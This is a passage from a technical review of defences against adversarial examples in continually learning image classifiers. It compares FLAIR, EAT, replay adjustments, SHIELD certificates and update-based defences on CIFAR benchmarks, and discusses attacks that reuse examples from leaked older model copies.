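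Suppose an alteration lowered the previous model's score for "rabbit" from 2.0 to 1.6. If the current model scores the clean picture at 2.5, the third part favours a score of 2.1 for the altered one, because the drop is again 0.4. For a small alteration $\delta$, the change is roughly

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives. Matching the change therefore preserves both the slope and the curvature of the outputs, though only in the directions that the training attack explores. Robust models usually have a flat loss around each picture, and Cho and colleagues found that ordinary methods lose this flatness as they learn new classes. A variant, FLAIR+, adds random changes to the training pictures, such as shifts in colour or rotation, to make up for scarce data.

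On CIFAR-100, learned in ten steps with 2,000 stored images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 13.45% for FLAIR and 14.43% for FLAIR+, compared with 8.20% for iCaRL with adversarial training. FLAIR also improved robust backward transfer from −17.92 to −7.87. Its accuracy varied by less than a point across random seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Old examples against defended models

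Kim and Lee trained models with TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on ten-step CIFAR-100 and attacked the final versions with adversarial examples from every earlier step. They show the results in a chart and state only one number in the text, a success rate of nearly 50% for FGSM examples from the ninth step. For examples from the same step, the rate was 82.2% against the undefended iCaRL model, which is the most closely related to these methods. Robust training therefore cut the success rate by about two fifths. If the outcomes for different pictures are independent, an attacker who submits two still has about a 75% chance that at least one works.

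FLAIR could even help old examples transfer. Its distillation preserves the previous model's response to an alteration, whether or not that response was a mistake. If an attack lowered the score for "rabbit" enough to fool the previous model, the third part of the loss trains the new model towards the same drop. Cho and colleagues found that, by the end of training on CIFAR-100, the gradients of the model's outputs had moved an average distance of 1.832 with plain adversarial training and 0.492 with FLAIR. If the gradients move less, the old and new models should have more attack directions in common.

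The flatness that FLAIR preserves has the opposite effect, because small gradients give any attack less to exploit. The distance between gradients also shrinks when the gradients are small, so it does not show how well their directions agree. Comparing old attacks with attacks made directly against the current model, using the same images, and also comparing each version's gradient directions, would show whether FLAIR only weakens all attacks or also makes old copies of the model less useful to an attacker.

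Bunzel and Schwarte report a mean gain of about 30% from robust training on their continual learners, with some drawbacks. This result is hard to compare with the 50% rate because a mean doesn't show whether the training weakened the oldest adversarial examples as much as recent ones.

Liu and colleagues tested four defences against SAE, the attack they designed to survive updates, with "skyscraper" as the target. The defences were adversarial training, transforming each picture before classification, filtering noise from the network's features, and random smoothing, which takes the classifier's most common label across many noisy copies of a picture. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures and the attack's average success rate over ten learning steps.

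| Defence | iCaRL, clean | iCaRL, attack | Foster, clean | Foster, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.28% | 70.97% | 71.15% | 62.35% |
| Adversarial training | 61.57% | 41.26% | 58.30% | 51.26% |
| Input transformations | 37.95% | 52.69% | 32.78% | 38.45% |
| Feature denoising | 52.33% | 64.80% | 43.10% | 58.52% |
| Random smoothing | 47.05% | 60.68% | 31.25% | 42.74% |

Adversarial training gave iCaRL the best trade-off, lowering attack success by 30 points and accuracy by 14. With Foster, it lowered attack success by 11 points and accuracy by 13. Input transformations protected Foster better but left it misclassifying two thirds of unaltered images, which few operators would accept.

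The size of the loss of accuracy is uncertain. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues report 62.85% for undefended iCaRL and 64.89% for undefended Foster on CIFAR-100, well below the figures in this table, and they do not explain the difference. They also do not say whether they recomputed the perturbation using the defended first model. This matters because an attacker who steals a model from an operator that uses adversarial training gets a defended copy, and a perturbation fitted to that copy might work better than one fitted to an undefended model.

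The budget of 32/255 is also four times the 8/255 that Bai and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used in training. Adversarial training gives no particular protection against perturbations larger than its training budget, so a smaller effect here would not be surprising. Adversarial training cut the attack's success against Foster by less than a fifth, but it cut success against iCaRL by about two fifths, much the same as Kim and Lee found at 8/255.

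### Defences tested only on direct attacks

Kwon and Kim proposed external adversarial training (EAT). At each learning step, the operator adversarially trains a separate network on the new classes alone, uses it to make adversarial examples, and then deletes it. The main model trains on those examples, the clean new images and the stored old ones. Because no adversarial examples are made against the main model during training, the new images aren't turned into attacks aimed at the few stored ones.

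With 200 stored CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary replay scored 49.50% on unaltered pictures and 13.15% under attack. Adversarial training changed these scores to 45.52% and 18.39%, and EAT changed them to 50.16% and 20.08%. Kwon and Kim tested with a mild four-step PGD attack, whose steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget. Under the 20-step attack that Mi and colleagues used, an undefended replay model with the same number of stored pictures scored 0.27%, so Kwon and Kim's figures probably overstate every method's robustness.

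EAT is still relevant to old attacks because it trains the main model on examples made with another network's weights. An operator could replace the temporary network with the leaked copy and train the next version on examples made from it. None of these studies tried that, and an attacker could respond by using a different attack method or combining several copies.

Mi and colleagues made two changes to replay with adversarial training. The first adjusts the score $h_i$ of each class during training:

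$$h'_i = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training pictures of class $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a tuned constant. In the last CIFAR-10 step, a memory of 200 pictures might hold 25 of each old class, while each new class has 5,000. Ignoring the constants, the adjustment then divides an old class's probability, relative to a new class's, by 200. An attacked streetcar no longer gets a high probability of being a train, so training pushes that score down less.

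The second change is to store only pictures that are harder to attack. The method runs a ten-step attack on each picture and stores the picture only if the model is wrong at fewer than five steps. TABA instead concentrates on the pictures where attacks fool the model most easily. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the score adjustment already in place, storing the harder-to-attack pictures raised accuracy under attack from 18.58% to 19.81%. This result and the failure to reproduce TABA's gain suggest that a small memory works better with typical pictures than with borderline ones.

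The next table compares direct AutoAttack results on ten-step CIFAR-100. Every model is a ResNet-18 with 2,000 stored images, and the attack budget is 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last column, calculated from the two accuracy figures, is the smallest share of correct answers that the attack could have overturned.

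| Method | Reported by | Clean | AutoAttack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, adversarial training | Cho and colleagues | 36.47% | 8.20% | 78% |
| TABA, their own version | Cho and colleagues | 28.44% | 7.16% | 75% |
| FLAIR | Cho and colleagues | 38.66% | 13.45% | 65% |
| FLAIR+ | Cho and colleagues | 38.04% | 14.43% | 62% |
| Replay, adversarial training | Mi and colleagues | 18.77% | 7.01% | 63% |
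| The same with both changes | Mi and colleagues | 31.93% | 9.16% | 71% |
| Replay, TRADES and both changes | Mi and colleagues | 28.73% | 11.02% | 62% |

Training details differ between the two papers, so small differences between their results mean little. The last column, the share of correct answers lost, is close to the success rate that Kim and Lee use, and it shows that this rate is a poor way to rank defences. The two changes raised accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack, yet the share lost rose from 63% to 71%. The improved model recognises many more pictures, and the additional ones are probably easier to attack. Tests of defences against old examples should therefore report accuracy alongside the success rate.

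AutoAttack, run directly on FLAIR, overturned at least 65% of its correct answers, so the 50% rate for FGSM examples from a copy one step old may be within 15 points of a much stronger direct attack. The comparison is rough because Kim and Lee trained their own models and tested the ninth copy on only 90 of the 100 classes.

### The gap to joint training

Models that learn in steps are less robust than a model trained on all the classes at once. Mi and colleagues trained a model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, and it scored 79.33% on unaltered pictures and 50.93% under a 20-step PGD attack. With 5,120 stored pictures, about a tenth of the training set, replay with adversarial training scored 27.28% under attack, and their two changes raised this to 31.31%. With 200 stored pictures, their best result was 19.85%. The continual learners reached about two fifths to three fifths of the jointly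 trained model's accuracy under attack.

Most of the gap disappears when each picture comes with its task number. The model then chooses between only two classes, and the best continual learner scored 69.25% under attack, compared with 74.63% for the joint model. The comparison isn't exact, because that continual learner used TRADES and the joint model used standard adversarial training. It still suggests that the main difficulty is distinguishing classes learned in different steps, which is also what makes class-incremental learning hard without an attacker.

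Kwon and Kim found the same contrast on CIFAR-10. Using adversarial examples in joint training slightly reduced ordinary accuracy and greatly improved robustness, while using them in replay reduced accuracy more and improved robustness less.

Joint training should help against old examples as well. The 20-step attack overturned at least 36% of the joint model's correct answers, compared with at least 51% for the replay model with both changes. If direct attacks find most of the pictures that a model can get wrong, old examples can't succeed much more often than that. An operator with the data and computing power to retrain from scratch would probably get more protection from robust joint training than from any published way of making the updates robust.

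### What a certificate implies for old examples

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the attack budget makes the model mislabel a picture, whereas a failed attack shows only that one method found no such alteration. If the current model has a certificate for a picture at 8/255, it correctly labels every altered version within 8/255, whichever copy of the model the attacker used. This holds for targeted and untargeted attacks, attacks that combine leaked copies, and methods not yet invented, so old examples within that budget don't need separate testing.

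Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, built a continual learner around such proofs. They replace each pixel value with an interval, from $\varepsilon$ below it to $\varepsilon$ above, and calculate the range of outputs that each layer could produce. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and offsets. For a unit that computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ within 0.1 of 0.5 and $x_2$ within 0.1 of 0.3, the midpoint is 0.7 and the half-width 0.3. The output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. After the last layer, the picture has a certificate if the lowest possible score for its true class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. These ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a model can be safe on a picture without having a certificate for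 it.

To limit forgetting, SHIELD uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. SHIELD learns a short list of numbers for each task, and the hypernetwork turns that list into the task's classifier. A penalty keeps the classifiers for earlier tasks nearly unchanged. Someone has to supply or infer the task before the right classifier can run, so the setting is closer to task-incremental learning than to the one where old attacks have caused concern.

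Krukowski and colleagues report accuracy under attack up to twice that of earlier methods. They measured it with two strong direct attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. This accuracy is not the same as the share of pictures with a certificate, and only those with a certificate are guaranteed protection from old adversarial examples.

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so the next update can invalidate it. Krukowski and colleagues give a condition for keeping it. Let $M$ be the gap between the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for any other. According to their theorem, the picture stays certified if the update changes none of its scores by more than $M/2$:

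$$\lVert f(x;\theta+h) - f(x;\theta)\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{1}{2}M$$

where $h$ is the change in the weights. As written, the condition is too weak, because it measures the change only at the unaltered picture. Take a model with a single pixel, $x = 0.5$, whose true class leads by 1 everywhere within 0.1 of that value. An update could change the lead to $1 + 20(x-0.5)$. The lead at 0.5 is still 1, so the condition holds, but at 0.4 the lead is −1 and the attack succeeds. The change would have to stay below $M/2$ for every altered picture within the budget. Recomputing the intervals after each update avoids the problem, provided the operator still has pictures to check.

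An operator can also use certificates to check submitted pictures that someone may have altered. Suppose the model labels a submitted picture "train", with proof that it gives every picture within 8/255 of it the same label. If the original was within that distance, the model would have labelled it "train" too, so the alteration did not change the label. The operator could have a person check pictures that lack such a proof. Alterations as large as the 32/255 that Liu and colleagues allowed fall outside this guarantee.

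### Updating as a defence

Ding and colleagues, who described the threat from a stolen version, also propose a way to train its replacement. For each version, the owner mixes data from a different hidden distribution into the training set, so the network learns some features unrelated to the task that differ between versions. An attack that exploits those features in the stolen version should work less well on the new one. The owner needs no new task data and can choose the hidden distributions so that later versions also resist an attacker who holds several old ones.

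This method makes the gradients of different versions less aligned, but not necessarily smaller. A direct attack on the new version may still work, so the protection ends if that version leaks too. Retraining from scratch does not seem to be enough, since old FGSM examples still fooled GDumb's final CIFAR-100 model on most of the pictures it otherwise classified correctly.

Ding and colleagues' method would be awkward to combine with class-incremental learning because it aims to make the new version of a model respond differently from the old one. Distillation keeps the new version's outputs close to the old version's, and FLAIR also keeps its responses to attacks close. An operator could apply distillation only to clean pictures and train on old adversarial examples with their correct labels, but it is unclear how much the versions can differ before the model starts to forget.

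Angioni and colleagues address a different problem, which is that an update may make a model vulnerable to attacks on inputs where the old model resisted them. Their robustness-congruent training fine-tunes the new model with adversarial training and adds a constraint that favours robustness on the inputs for which no attack had succeeded before the update. Users then see fewer cases in which a supposedly safer version fails under attack on an input where the previous version did not.

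A model can meet either aim without meeting the other. Suppose attacks fool the old version on 60 of 100 pictures.

| | Old examples that still work | Pictures that withstood attacks before but not after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement A | 5 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Replacement B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

Replacement A meets Ding and colleagues' goal because it makes the stolen copy nearly useless to an attacker, but new attacks succeed on 20 pictures that used to be safe. Replacement B fully meets Angioni and colleagues' goal, but the old copy remains as useful to an attacker as before. An operator worried about a leak should therefore measure how many of the leaked copy's adversarial examples still fool the candidate model, which only requires running them through it before release.

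Robust backward transfer can hide both problems. It is an average, so if 20 pictures become vulnerable and 20 others become safe, the score doesn't change. Ding et al. and Angioni et al. both worked with models whose classes stay the same. When each step adds classes, a replacement model could also fail because a new class outscores the correct one, and neither method was designed to prevent that.
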